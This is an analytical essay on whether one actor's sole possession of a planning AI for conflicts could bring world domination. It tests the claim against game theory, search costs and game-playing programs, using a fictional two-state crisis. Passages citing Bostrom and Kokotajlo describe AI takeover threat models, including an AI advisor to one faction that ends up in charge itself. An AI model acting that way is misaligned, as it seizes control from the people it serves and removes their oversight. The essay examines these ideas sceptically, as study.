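# Decisive strategic advantage from exhaustive planning: could the sole owner of a planning AI win every contest?

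## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Game theory is the mathematical study of contests in which each side's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its founders studied parlour games, but strategists soon applied it to wars, crises and markets. A planner is an AI system, such as a chess program, that searches possible sequences of moves and replies and recommends the next move. The claim concerns a planner for conflict between states, firms or factions.

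In its strongest form, the claim is that only one actor owns a planner that can plan much further ahead than any human staff. The owner's army, economy and technology need be no better than anyone else's. Before each move, the planner works through the moves open to its owner, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on to the end of the contest. The owner can wait, because an opponent who commits troops, money or reputation to one course gives up others, which leaves fewer possibilities to search. The planner then picks a line of play that no reply can defeat. The owner wins, carries the gains into the next contest, and keeps beating everyone else until nobody can resist.

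The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that end state a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence* (2014), commenting under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives Bostrom's definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The same participant suggests that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb may have met that definition. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. If people can argue about whether sole possession of the bomb was enough, a planner that wins one crisis, or several, is still some way short of a decisive strategic advantage.

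### Who has put forward something like it

The claim has no founding paper. Its parts appear in different works written over about seventy-five years, and most of the writers had doubts about the ideas.

The oldest statement close to this claim is by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Triclot, in *La machine à gouverner* (2010), calls the review's headline, "toward the governing machine", sensational. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect data on production, markets and opinion, work out how the situation would most probably develop, and find the most favourable decision. He thought chess-playing machines showed that the last step was possible. Wiener printed the passage in English in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In that version, the machine would let the state "beat every player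 of a human game other than itself" by offering each of them a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

Dubarle's French, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), is a little more careful than Wiener's version. Dubarle uses the verb *acculer* (to corner) where Wiener has "beat". He also says that human affairs resemble the games of the mathematician John von Neumann, except that they have incomplete rules, a fairly large number of leading players and a great variety of data. Wiener's version presents that caveat as a remark about other games.

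Dubarle then takes back much of this. He writes that prediction is unstable because the rules of the human game change while people play it, partly because players react to each result. His example is the Gallup organisation's failure to predict the American presidential election a few weeks earlier. He could see two conditions that might stabilise the game. Either most players are ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or they are willing to leave the decisions to one or a few people. Under the first condition, rivals must both lack a machine and fail to understand what is happening to them.

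Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories suggested that a chess machine might be the first step toward a machine that evaluates military situations and determines the best move at each stage. Wiener thought this was an imminent danger, but he did not expect the machine to dominate by itself, because it could not yet take account of the wide range of things that people might do. He was more worried that rulers would use it, crude as it was, to tighten their control over everyone else.

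The most compact modern version of the claim is in Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018). He asks whether narrow AI, meaning AI that is strong in some fields without general intelligence, could give one power enough of a lead to police the world and prevent the creation of superintelligence. One route he lists is "strategic dominance", which means building a detailed model of the world and playing it like a board game. If someone could formalise nuclear strategy as fully as the game of Go, he writes, the country with the more powerful AI would win. The system he sketches would combine a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, with a model of the world, either made by hand or drawn from simulations that use data about people. Perhaps a further system would turn any real situation into a game.

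Turchin calls this the most straightforward way but also a less likely one, since a perfect model is improbable without general AI and the real world is chaotic. The passage is a few lines in a list, with no supporting calculation, and its claim depends mostly on the condition that such a model exists. Go has an agreed board, rules and scoring, but strategists have no equivalent for a nuclear crisis.

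Bostrom's book lists several "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to the reading-group summary in *Superintelligence 8*, one of them is "strategizing", the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Others include social manipulation and the ability to amplify one's own intelligence. The claim at issue takes strategizing alone and assumes that a human controls it. That assumption matters because the human might lose control to the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, comments on KatjaGrace's page that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them. In his scenario, the AI ends up in charge instead of the faction it advised.

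The forum writer benwr goes further than Bostrom in singling out strategy. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr argues that the threshold to watch is the "strategically superhuman" agent, one that outdoes the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills include predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning over years. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with no money would achieve little, benwr answered that such an agent doesn't qualify, because the definition already includes the resources to act. That is a reasonable way to define a danger threshold but a bad way to define a planner, because if the planner's owner has superior resources by definition, "the owner wins" is also close to true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if the owner starts with ordinary means.

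The part about sole ownership appears most plainly in a comment thread under Ozzie Gooen's essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). A reader feared that strategic ability might be the last missing piece of an AI able to take over the world. Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision-analysis tools, tried in his reply to spell out the view behind this worry and proposed calling it "Strategic Determinism". In his reconstruction, strategic thinking is the main bottleneck to AI progress. Once someone solves it, capabilities improve greatly, mainly because the AI can then improve itself, and the future is more or less settled. A firm with sole access to a language model with this skill would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

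Gooen does not hold this view, which he calls "too clean". He expects strategic skill to improve gradually, with limited benefits along the way. He guesses that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective per year. In the essay itself, he guesses that a 20% improvement in big-picture strategy might add only 0.5% to an organisation's profits, because organisations tend to succeed through fundamental advantages such as a monopoly, or by executing a long list of details well. He adds that bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, with the right advice available but ignored. None of these figures is based on measurement, and a company's profits are a poor proxy for success in war. Much of the case for the view he describes also relies on self-improvement, which a planner that only plans would lack.

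### Two states in a crisis

To illustrate the terms, suppose two fictional states, Arvel and Brenn, dispute control of a strait. The crisis lasts 26 weeks. The states take turns making one move a week, starting with Arvel, so each makes 13 moves. Each move is a choice among ten options, such as sending patrols, imposing sanctions, offering talks, calling up reserves or doing nothing. The two states are equal in arms and wealth, but Arvel owns a planner and Brenn has only its human staff.

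The game tree of this crisis is a diagram of every possible move, reply and outcome. It starts from a single point in week 1, where it splits into ten branches, and it splits again each week until week 26. The branching factor is the average number of options a player has at each point, here ten. A player's lookahead is the number of moves ahead they examine before choosing. We assume for now that both governments see everything that happens and that the crisis is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

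Solving such a tree means starting at the end. This example covers the last two weeks and, to keep the numbers small, cuts each state's options from ten to two. Arvel moves in week 25, Brenn replies in week 26, and the crisis ends. The scores below are made up.

| Arvel in week 25 | Brenn in week 26 | Arvel's score | Brenn's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Send escorts | −2 | +2 |
| Blockade | Back down | +8 | −8 |
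| Offer talks | Stall | +1 | −1 |
| Offer talks | Accept | +3 | −3 |

Brenn chooses last, so the analysis starts with Brenn's choice. After a blockade, Brenn gets +2 by sending escorts and −8 otherwise, so Brenn sends them and the blockade is worth −2 to Arvel. After an offer of talks, Brenn gets −1 by stalling and −3 otherwise, so Brenn stalls and the offer is worth +1 to Arvel. Arvel offers talks because +1 is better than −2. This procedure, called backward induction, solves the last decision first, assigns its value to the point before it, and repeats until the first move has a value.

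The example also shows the value of lookahead. Suppose Arvel ignores Brenn's interests and treats the reply as a coin toss. The blockade then looks worth 3 on average (halfway between −2 and +8) and the talks only 2, so Arvel blockades. Brenn sends escorts, and Arvel finishes on −2. With one more move of lookahead, Arvel would have chosen the talks and finished on +1, three points better.

But this gains Arvel only +1. However far ahead Arvel plans, it can reach the +8 in the tree only if Brenn makes a mistake. If Brenn would back down from a blockade with probability *q*, the blockade is worth −2 + 10*q* on average. Assuming Brenn would stall in any talks, that beats +1 when *q* is above 0.3. So if Brenn is nervous enough, the blockade is the better gamble and backward induction gives the wrong advice. Wiener made the general point in his 1960 essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences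 of Automation*. He wrote that following every best reply to every best reply is impossible in a complicated game, and that there is no reason to think it the best policy against an opponent with limits of his own. The tree does not include *q*, so Arvel would have to estimate it from knowledge of Brenn's leaders.

### What Zermelo's theorem guarantees

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the result that gives the claim much of its appeal. In its modern form, it covers two-player games in which the players take turns and see everything, chance plays no part, and play must end after a limited number of moves in a win, a loss or a draw. In every such game, exactly one of three things is true: the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Wiener credits the result to von Neumann and states it for chess, saying that perfect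 play would always end in a win for White, always in a win for Black, or, most probably, always in a draw.

Backward induction gives a short proof. It labels each final position with its result, then works back one move at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one option leads to a win for that player, and a loss if every option leads to a loss. Otherwise it is a draw. The tree is finite, so the labels eventually reach the starting position.

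The theorem assigns a label to the position, whoever is playing it, so being able to compute the whole tree does not guarantee a win. If the Arvel–Brenn crisis is a draw from week 1, a perfect planner gets Arvel a draw against good play, and if it is a win for Brenn, Arvel can avoid losing only if Brenn makes a mistake. Equal arms and wealth don't determine which of these holds. The theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes to work out the label, and nobody yet knows the label for chess.

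Zermelo's conditions are also strict. If there is a third state, two of them can combine against the one with the planner. If war would harm both sides more than winning the strait would benefit them, the game is no longer zero-sum. Backward induction still works on a finite tree that everyone can see, but its answer is now a prediction of what sensible players would do rather than a result that either can force. Dubarle's choice between ruin and co-operation arises in a game of this kind, because two states in a strictly zero-sum game would have nothing to co-operate about.

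### When the opponent can toss a coin

Hidden information breaks the method in another way. Information is hidden when at least one player cannot see some fact about the position, so different positions look the same to that player. Suppose Brenn sends a shipment of arms through either the northern or the southern channel, and Arvel can patrol only one. Arvel scores +1 for catching the shipment and −1 for missing it, and Brenn's scores are the reverse. Arvel cannot choose a separate response for each position because it doesn't know which one it is in.

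Brenn's best course is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among moves at random with set probabilities. If Brenn goes north with probability *p*, Arvel averages *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, by patrolling the north and 1 − 2*p* by patrolling the south. Both are zero at *p* = ½. However powerful Arvel's planner is, it cannot average more than zero if Brenn tosses a fair coin and keeps the result secret. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this sort if the players may randomise.

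A planner could still profit if Brenn randomises badly. If Brenn's staff choose the north 60% of the time and Arvel notices, a northern patrol earns 0.2 per shipment on average. Spies who learn how the coin fell would gain Arvel more, but that is an advantage in information (a separate route on Turchin's list) and has little to do with foresight.

In both the open crisis and the hidden shipment, anything Arvel wins beyond the value of the game comes from Brenn's errors. Much of the game theory of Wiener's day assumed players of unlimited ability. Wiener thought the Soviets had improved on this by treating the players' psychological limits, especially fatigue, as part of the game. For a believer in the planner, this is the more promising line of argument, because human opponents make many mistakes over six months.

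### The premises

To get from "Arvel owns a planner" to "Arvel dominates the world", the claim needs six things to be true.

1. **The contest can be searched.** The planner must reach the end of the game tree, or get far enough that it can judge unfinished positions reliably.
2. **Waiting helps.** A commitment is a move or binding promise that cannot be taken back once made. Brenn's commitments have to cost Brenn more than the delay costs Arvel.
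3. **A planning lead wins reliably.** Seeing further must produce wins against competent people who see some distance themselves, and from level or slightly worse positions as well as good ones.
4. **Events are predictable far enough ahead.** Dubarle doubted this in 1948, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have more recently objected that the world is too chaotic for very long plans to pay.
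5. **Rivals lack a planner.** They must lack one for as long as the whole campaign takes. Wiener already thought that a rough human equivalent of Dubarle's machine was at work on both sides of the Cold War.
6. **Plans turn into control.** People have to carry out the moves, and the losers of one contest have to stay beaten while the owner turns to the next.

The strong claim fails if any of these steps fails. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the whole claim has about a 26% chance of being true. The steps are not fully independent, since a predictable world is also easier to search, so the true figure could be higher. The calculation is meant only to show why finding each step plausible is not enough reason to believe the whole claim.

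Weaker claims can hold even if one of the premises is false. A planner that wins somewhat more often than a good general staff would be very valuable to Arvel, even if Brenn sometimes holds out. It might bring what the AI researcher Kaj Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, a lead large enough to do great harm or gain much, but not to dominate the world. Turchin himself places most of what narrow AI could do in this category.

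## Checking whether the contest can be searched to the end

Simple arithmetic is enough for a rough test of the first premise. If every position offers *b* options (the branching factor) and the contest lasts *d* moves, the game tree contains *b^d* lines of play, because each extra move multiplies the number by *b*. The Arvel–Brenn crisis has ten options at each of 26 moves, so its tree contains 10^26 lines. A computer that checked 10^18 lines a second would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to search them all, but the crisis lasts six months.

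### How pruning shrinks the tree

A search can skip most of the tree and still return the exact answer. The last two weeks of the crisis show how the standard method, alpha-beta pruning, does this. Suppose the planner examines the offer of talks first and finds it worth +1 to Arvel. It then turns to the blockade and finds that Brenn can answer with escorts, which leaves Arvel at −2. The planner can stop there, because Brenn will never pick a reply that is better for Arvel than −2, and Arvel can already get +1 from the talks. So the planner needs only three of the four outcomes. It would have needed all four if it had started with the blockade, so the search skips more when it tries good moves first.

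*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that pruning can, at best, cut the work from *b^d* positions to about *b^(d/2)*. A proof that Arvel can secure some result must cover every reply by Brenn but needs only one good move at each of Arvel's turns. The tree therefore branches, in effect, only on every other move, which halves the exponent.

The table below applies this to the original crisis and to some larger ones. The times assume ideal pruning and 10^18 evaluations a second.

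| Crisis | Lines of play | With ideal pruning | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 moves, 10 options | 10^26 | 10^13 | 10 microseconds |
| 52 moves, 10 options | 10^52 | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 104 moves, 10 options | 10^104 | 10^52 | 3 × 10^26 years |
| 26 moves, 100,000 options | 10^130 | 10^65 | 3 × 10^39 years |

The original crisis is easy to search. But doubling the length of a crisis squares the number of lines, so a 52-week crisis takes three years to search and a 104-week crisis is hopeless. Adding options also makes the search much longer, and a real government has more than ten a week. If it has five instruments (say the fleet, sanctions, talks, reserves and propaganda) with ten settings each, it has 100,000 combinations to choose from every week, as in the last row.

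These counts somewhat overstate the search required, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results need not search that position twice. This saves a great deal of searching in board games. It would probably save less in a crisis, because a threat followed by a concession leaves the two governments in a different situation than the reverse order would.

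### What people have actually solved

Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached a position in that database, which took roughly 10^14 computations. The project began in 1989, stalled in 1996 and resumed in 2001. It used more than 200 processors at its peak.

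Faster hardware helped a lot. The tables for eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time and one month in 2001. But alpha-beta search alone would still have had to cover about 10^21 positions, even under assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic. The tables made the search feasible because checkers forces players to capture, which soon clears the board. Crises have no such rule, and may well get more complicated as they go on.

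Othello is the larger and more recent case. Takizawa (2023), in the preprint *Othello is Solved*, reports that it too is a draw. Othello has about 10^58 possible games but only about 10^28 positions, and the proof required searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. The program examined about 12 million positions a second per gigahertz on each processor core. At that rate, the whole search would take a single 3-gigahertz core about 1,300 years. The same core could solve the 26-week crisis in about three days if the pruning were ideal, but reaching the table's 10^18 evaluations a second would require about 28 billion such cores.

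Chess is far too large to search to the end. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions between 10^40 and 10^50, roughly the square of the number for checkers. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play. He assumed about 30 options per position, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a move and a reply, and 40 such pairs in a typical game. The exact results are for endings. By 2018 there were complete tables for positions with seven pieces or fewer, including kings.

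In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that for chess generalised to an *n*-by-*n* board, any algorithm that always plays perfectly, however clever, needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Their proof doesn't rule out a shortcut for the ordinary 8-by-8 board, and some games with huge game trees, such as the matchstick game Nim, have simple solutions. But anyone who hopes for a shortcut in real conflicts has to explain why those conflicts should be more like Nim than like chess.

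Even a complete solution might not help its owner win. Checkers and Othello are both draws with perfect play, and to prove a draw one only has to show how each side can avoid losing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that when one side makes a losing mistake, their proof may not contain the winning reply. Takizawa likewise gives no guarantee that the Othello software will exploit a blunder. A strong program would usually find the win by ordinary search, but the proof itself adds little when Brenn makes a mistake, which is when Arvel needs it most.

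### What strong programs do instead

Chess programs have beaten world champions for decades, and chess remains unsolved. Their strength must come from something other than exhaustive search.

The oldest method is search to a limited depth, which *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) traces to Shannon's 1950 paper. The program builds the tree only part of the way, say eight moves deep. Because the game isn't over yet, the program scores each position where the search stops with an evaluation function, a formula that in chess might weigh the remaining pieces and king safety. It then applies backward induction to these estimates as if they were true results, plays the best first move, waits for the reply and starts again.

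Mirrokni and colleagues also cite the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess players at every level think in much this way. The stronger players judged positions better and knew better which branches to follow. So Arvel's planner would do the same kind of thing as Brenn's staff, but more of it. It would also need to assign a number to a position such as "reserves called up, talks stalled, two allies wavering", and its advice could be no more reliable than that number.

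Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort less evenly. The account here follows Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Each round starts at the present position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the option with the highest value of

average score so far + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of visits to that option, and *c* sets how much the program explores. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program estimates its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with a neural network. It adds the position to the tree and averages the estimate into every position along the path. When time runs out, it plays the option with the best average.

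Suppose that after 100 rounds Arvel's planner has tried the talks 90 times, with an average score of 0.5, and the blockade 10 times, with an average of 0.3. If *c* is 1, the formula gives about 0.73 for the talks and 0.98 for the blockade, so the planner tries the blockade next. If the blockade keeps scoring badly, its bonus shrinks and the planner goes back to the talks. The search tree therefore grows deepest where the moves look promising.

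AlphaZero adds learning to this search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. By playing against itself, it learned which moves tend to be good and how positions tend to turn out, and it uses both to guide its search. Within 24 hours it was beating a world-champion program in each game.

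MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, comes closer to the world model that Turchin imagined because it can search without a copy of the rules, an ability that a planner for real conflicts seems to need. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second predicts how those numbers will change after a given move and what reward will follow, and a third estimates good moves and the likely result. The search relies entirely on these predictions. MuZero learned its model from a vast number of games, correcting its predictions against what actually happened, and it could start a new game whenever it needed one, whereas Arvel has only one strait and perhaps a handful of earlier crises to learn from.

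### When looking further makes things worse

When exhaustive search is impossible, a planner can still search as far ahead as its hardware allows. Searching further ahead usually helps, but not always. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) studies a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for other purposes. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left, which decides the winner. The number of ones on the remaining board is a sensible evaluation function, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

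Nau calculated how often a search would pick the right move when one option won and the other lost. With seven moves or fewer to go, searching deeper tended to help. In longer games, it made the choice worse increasingly often, unless the search got almost to the end. This is partly because backward induction uses estimates as if they were exact. At every level it takes the highest or lowest of several unreliable estimates, and the most extreme one often has the largest error.

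Chess mostly avoids this, probably because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise later work in which Nau and others found the effect strongest where there are many options, where neighbouring positions differ sharply in value, and where the evaluation function has only a few possible scores. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations outside invented games too, in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

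Nguyen and Ramanujan show that Monte Carlo search can suffer from it too, even with a perfect evaluation function. Their theorem needs an extreme setting, though. With 1,000 rounds of search, *c* would have to be about 8,500, compared with 1 in the example above. Their experiments are more worrying, because the effect appeared in a range of artificial games.

A crisis offers many options, and assessments of it are often as coarse as "going well" or "going badly". It is harder to say whether neighbouring positions differ sharply, because most weeks are much like the week before, but a single event, such as a collision between two ships, can change the situation suddenly. Arvel would have to test whether extra lookahead improves its planner's advice rather than assume that it does.

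### Why hidden information breaks the method

All the methods so far work out what a position is worth by looking only at what can follow from it. That fails when players have secrets, as with Brenn's arms shipment. If Arvel's planner starts its search at the moment of choosing a patrol and assumes the shipment is equally likely to go north or south, both patrols are worth zero, so it can recommend the north every time without any error in its arithmetic. But once Brenn notices, he will send every shipment south, and Arvel will score −1 each time.

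The odds that make the two patrols equal come from Brenn's earlier choice, which depends on how Brenn expects Arvel to patrol. Neither the choice nor the expectation appears in the part of the tree the planner searched. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020), which mainly studies how to exploit short-sighted opponents, gives an example from poker. A player who bets all the good hands and only calls with the bad ones soon becomes easy to read, even if each decision looks sensible by itself. The player has to balance the strategy across all the hands they might hold.

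Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, began with a "blueprint", a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game. As a hand went on and less of the game tree remained, it solved the rest again in finer detail. The new solution might have a weakness that the blueprint did not, so Libratus did the calculation as if the opponent could choose, for each hand she might hold, between facing the new strategy and facing the old one. If she never gains by choosing the new strategy, it is no easier to exploit than the blueprint.

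Pluribus, which in 2019 became the first superhuman program for poker with more than two players, could stop searching before the end of a hand. At the point where the search stopped, it let each player choose among several ready-made strategies for the rest of the game, so a line of play had to hold up against all of them. With a single fixed estimate at that point, Pluribus would in effect have assumed that its opponents would continue in one particular way, and it could have planned a line that worked only against that. Kroer and Sandholm note that a very small number of these continuation strategies was enough for strong play.

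### Stratego and Generals.io

Poker has little hidden information compared with a war. In Texas hold'em, a player's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 pairs. In Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The poker methods need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so they work only when that number is small, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

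Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues at DeepMind judged Stratego's search space intractable, so they trained a program, DeepNash, to choose its moves without search (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, but the best human players were still ahead.

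Ataraxos, a program built by Sokota and colleagues, brought search back to Stratego. One of its networks proposes moves and predicts results, and another estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well. Training it cost a few thousand dollars. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while the program could not adapt to him.

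Generals.io is an online game of territory and armies in which both players move at the same time and see only the squares next to their own. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A player who holds 20 squares can have about 160 options each turn, and turns last half a second. If the number of options stayed the same, one player would have up to about 10^57 possible sequences of moves in 13 seconds. The program chooses moves based on what it has learned tends to work, without searching any of these sequences to the end of the game.

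These results support the case for planners and weaken a common objection, that secrecy and bluff put war games beyond the reach of machines. But the programs still lose some games. The Generals.io program lost about a quarter of its games to one of the two players and more than a third to the other. Strong play under hidden information involves randomising and taking risks, however far ahead a program can plan.

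### What a real conflict lacks

Sokota and colleagues think their methods bring practical AI within reach for many strategic problems, provided someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator of Generals.io by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and the simulated board matched the real one on every square at every turn. No one can check a simulator of a dispute over a strait this way, because such a dispute has no complete list of legal moves, no fixed rules and no agreed scores.

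A planner can solve its tree correctly and still give bad advice if the tree omits a move. In week 25, Arvel's planner recommended talks because Brenn's best reply was to stall, which left Arvel on +1. Suppose Brenn had another reply that nobody put in the tree, such as publishing Arvel's secret terms, and that it would leave Arvel on −4. The blockade, at −2, would then have been better than talks. A faster computer would have given the same advice, because it would have searched the same incomplete tree.

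The scores can also be wrong. If Brenn's leaders would rather back down than risk a clash at sea, the week-25 table misstates their scores and the blockade brings Arvel +8, but the leaders have good reason to hide that preference. The rules can also change during the contest, as Dubarle saw, for instance if a parliament takes the decision away from the government.

Game theorists have begun to study players who are unaware of parts of the game they are playing or mistake it for another. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018) reviews some of this work and remarks that backward induction is little help in predicting how people play, even in chess or Go.

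A planner could be very useful without getting everything right at the start. It can add Brenn's surprise to the tree and search again, as chess programs do after every move, and it may find options that a human staff would miss. But Arvel would no longer have a line of play that no reply can defeat, only a good move based on present information. This supports only a weaker form of the first premise, that the planner is better at selective search.

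### The check

A contest passes in the strong form only if someone can write down the moves, rules and scores, estimate *b* and *d*, and show that about *b^(d/2)* evaluations fit into the time available. If players have hidden information, the method must also solve for strategies across the whole tree. A few narrow contests might pass, such as a short auction with published rules. A contest passes in the weaker form only if the planner judges unfinished positions well in new cases and gives better advice as it looks further ahead.

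The claim fails the check if opponents regularly make moves outside the tree, if the scores are guesses that nobody has compared with real outcomes, or if the only evidence comes from a simulator that its owner cannot test against real events. On present evidence, a long crisis between states fails the strong form because its tree is too large to search. It would still fail with fast enough computers, because nobody can write down the tree.

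Chess programs beat everyone by examining a tiny part of the game tree and judging it well. They learned to judge it from huge numbers of games whose rules never changed. People often mistakenly infer from their success that these programs see every possibility, and that a bigger computer could do the same for war.

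## Checking whether waiting for the opponent to commit helps

The second premise is that even if Arvel's planner cannot search the whole crisis, it might be able to search what is left after Brenn has committed itself. Waiting can help Arvel both by leaving fewer moves to search and by letting it respond to a move it has seen instead of one it has to guess.

### The saving in search

This saving is small. Each move that Arvel observes divides the number of remaining lines of play by the branching factor, so the 10^26 lines of the original crisis become 10^25. A planner that can only search part of the way gains about one more move of lookahead. In the 104-week crisis, Arvel could wait until only 26 weeks remain, when the search becomes easy. But doing nothing is one of the ten options, so Arvel would have used 39 of its 52 moves on it by then.

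A commitment that binds Brenn for the rest of the crisis reduces the search more. Suppose that in week 2 of the original crisis Brenn signs a treaty that leaves it five options a week instead of ten. Brenn has twelve moves left, so the tree shrinks by a further factor of 2^12, or about 4,000, which is enough to look three or four moves further ahead. But the 104-week crisis would still have about 10^88 lines even if Brenn had only five options throughout.

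### The value of seeing the move

The stronger argument for waiting is that a known move is easier to answer. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* points out that a player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose.

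Suppose Arvel wins when the coins match. If both sides show their coins at the same moment and Brenn tosses a fair coin to decide, Arvel wins 50% of the time whatever it does, as with the hidden shipments. If Brenn has to show its coin first, Arvel can copy it and win every time. Arvel's planner adds nothing in either case, because a child could do equally well.

The 50% is an example of what game theorists call the minimax guarantee. How it works is clearer when the stakes are uneven. Brenn again sends arms through the northern or the southern channel, but now only large ships use the northern one, so catching a shipment there is worth +3 to Arvel. Catching one in the south is worth +1, and missing one in either channel is worth −1. If Brenn sends one shipment in three through the north, Arvel averages 1/3 whichever channel it patrols. If Arvel patrols the north one time in three, it averages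 1/3 whichever channel Brenn uses. So Brenn can hold Arvel to an average of 1/3, and Arvel can guarantee itself that much. By von Neumann's theorem, these two figures are always equal in games of this kind. Either side could publish its odds without lowering its guarantee, as long as it kept each individual choice secret.

The timing changes the result a great deal:

| Who sees what | Arvel's average score |
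|---|---|
| Arvel sees the shipment before choosing a patrol | +1 |
| Neither side sees the other's choice | +1/3 |
| Brenn sees the patrol before choosing a channel | −1 |

The premise is strongest in zero-sum games, where seeing the opponent's move without giving anything up can never hurt Arvel. It could always ignore what it saw and keep the same odds as before.

A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins at rock-paper-scissors by seeing the human player's move before choosing its own. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a camera that reads the shape of the player's hand every 2 milliseconds. The software finds a fingertip and counts the changes between black and white along a line just behind it to tell how many fingers are out. A person takes about 60 milliseconds to form the shape. The robot starts to move about 30 milliseconds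 after the person does and finishes within another 30, too fast for the person to notice. Katsuki and colleagues claim a winning rate of 100% but don't say how many games were played.

The robot, whose controller was a PC running Windows XP, doesn't plan or predict anything. It wins by moving second in a game whose rules require both players to move at the same time. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) opens with a human example, in which the tennis player Andre Agassi explains how he broke Boris Becker's serve. Becker would stick out his tongue just before tossing the ball, and Agassi could tell from its position where the serve would go.

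Both cases depend on how fast the side that waits can physically respond after seeing the opponent's move. If Arvel's patrol ships need three weeks to reach the northern channel and Brenn's shipment gets through in two, then seeing the shipment leave port doesn't help Arvel. A better planner won't make the ships faster, although it might have led Arvel to station some of them closer beforehand.

### When the best answer is to give way

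The free look can do harm once the game is no longer zero-sum. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would like the other to swerve. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). With Arvel's rank first, the table is:

| | Brenn swerves | Brenn drives on |
|---|---|---|
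| **Arvel swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Arvel drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Arvel can predict Brenn's choice perfectly, and Brenn knows it. If Brenn decides to drive on, Arvel will foresee this and swerve, because 2 is better than 1. If Brenn decides to swerve, Arvel will drive on. Brenn therefore gets 4 by driving on and 2 by swerving, so it drives on. Arvel has to swerve because it foresees this choice.

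The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007), a book on theology, first published in 1983, about games between humans and a God-like being. He stresses that the book is not a scientific work, because it doesn't test a theory. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that the paradox can arise in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Chicken is one of the six. He adds that the opponent must know about the omniscience. If Brenn has never heard of Arvel's planner, it may well swerve out of fear.

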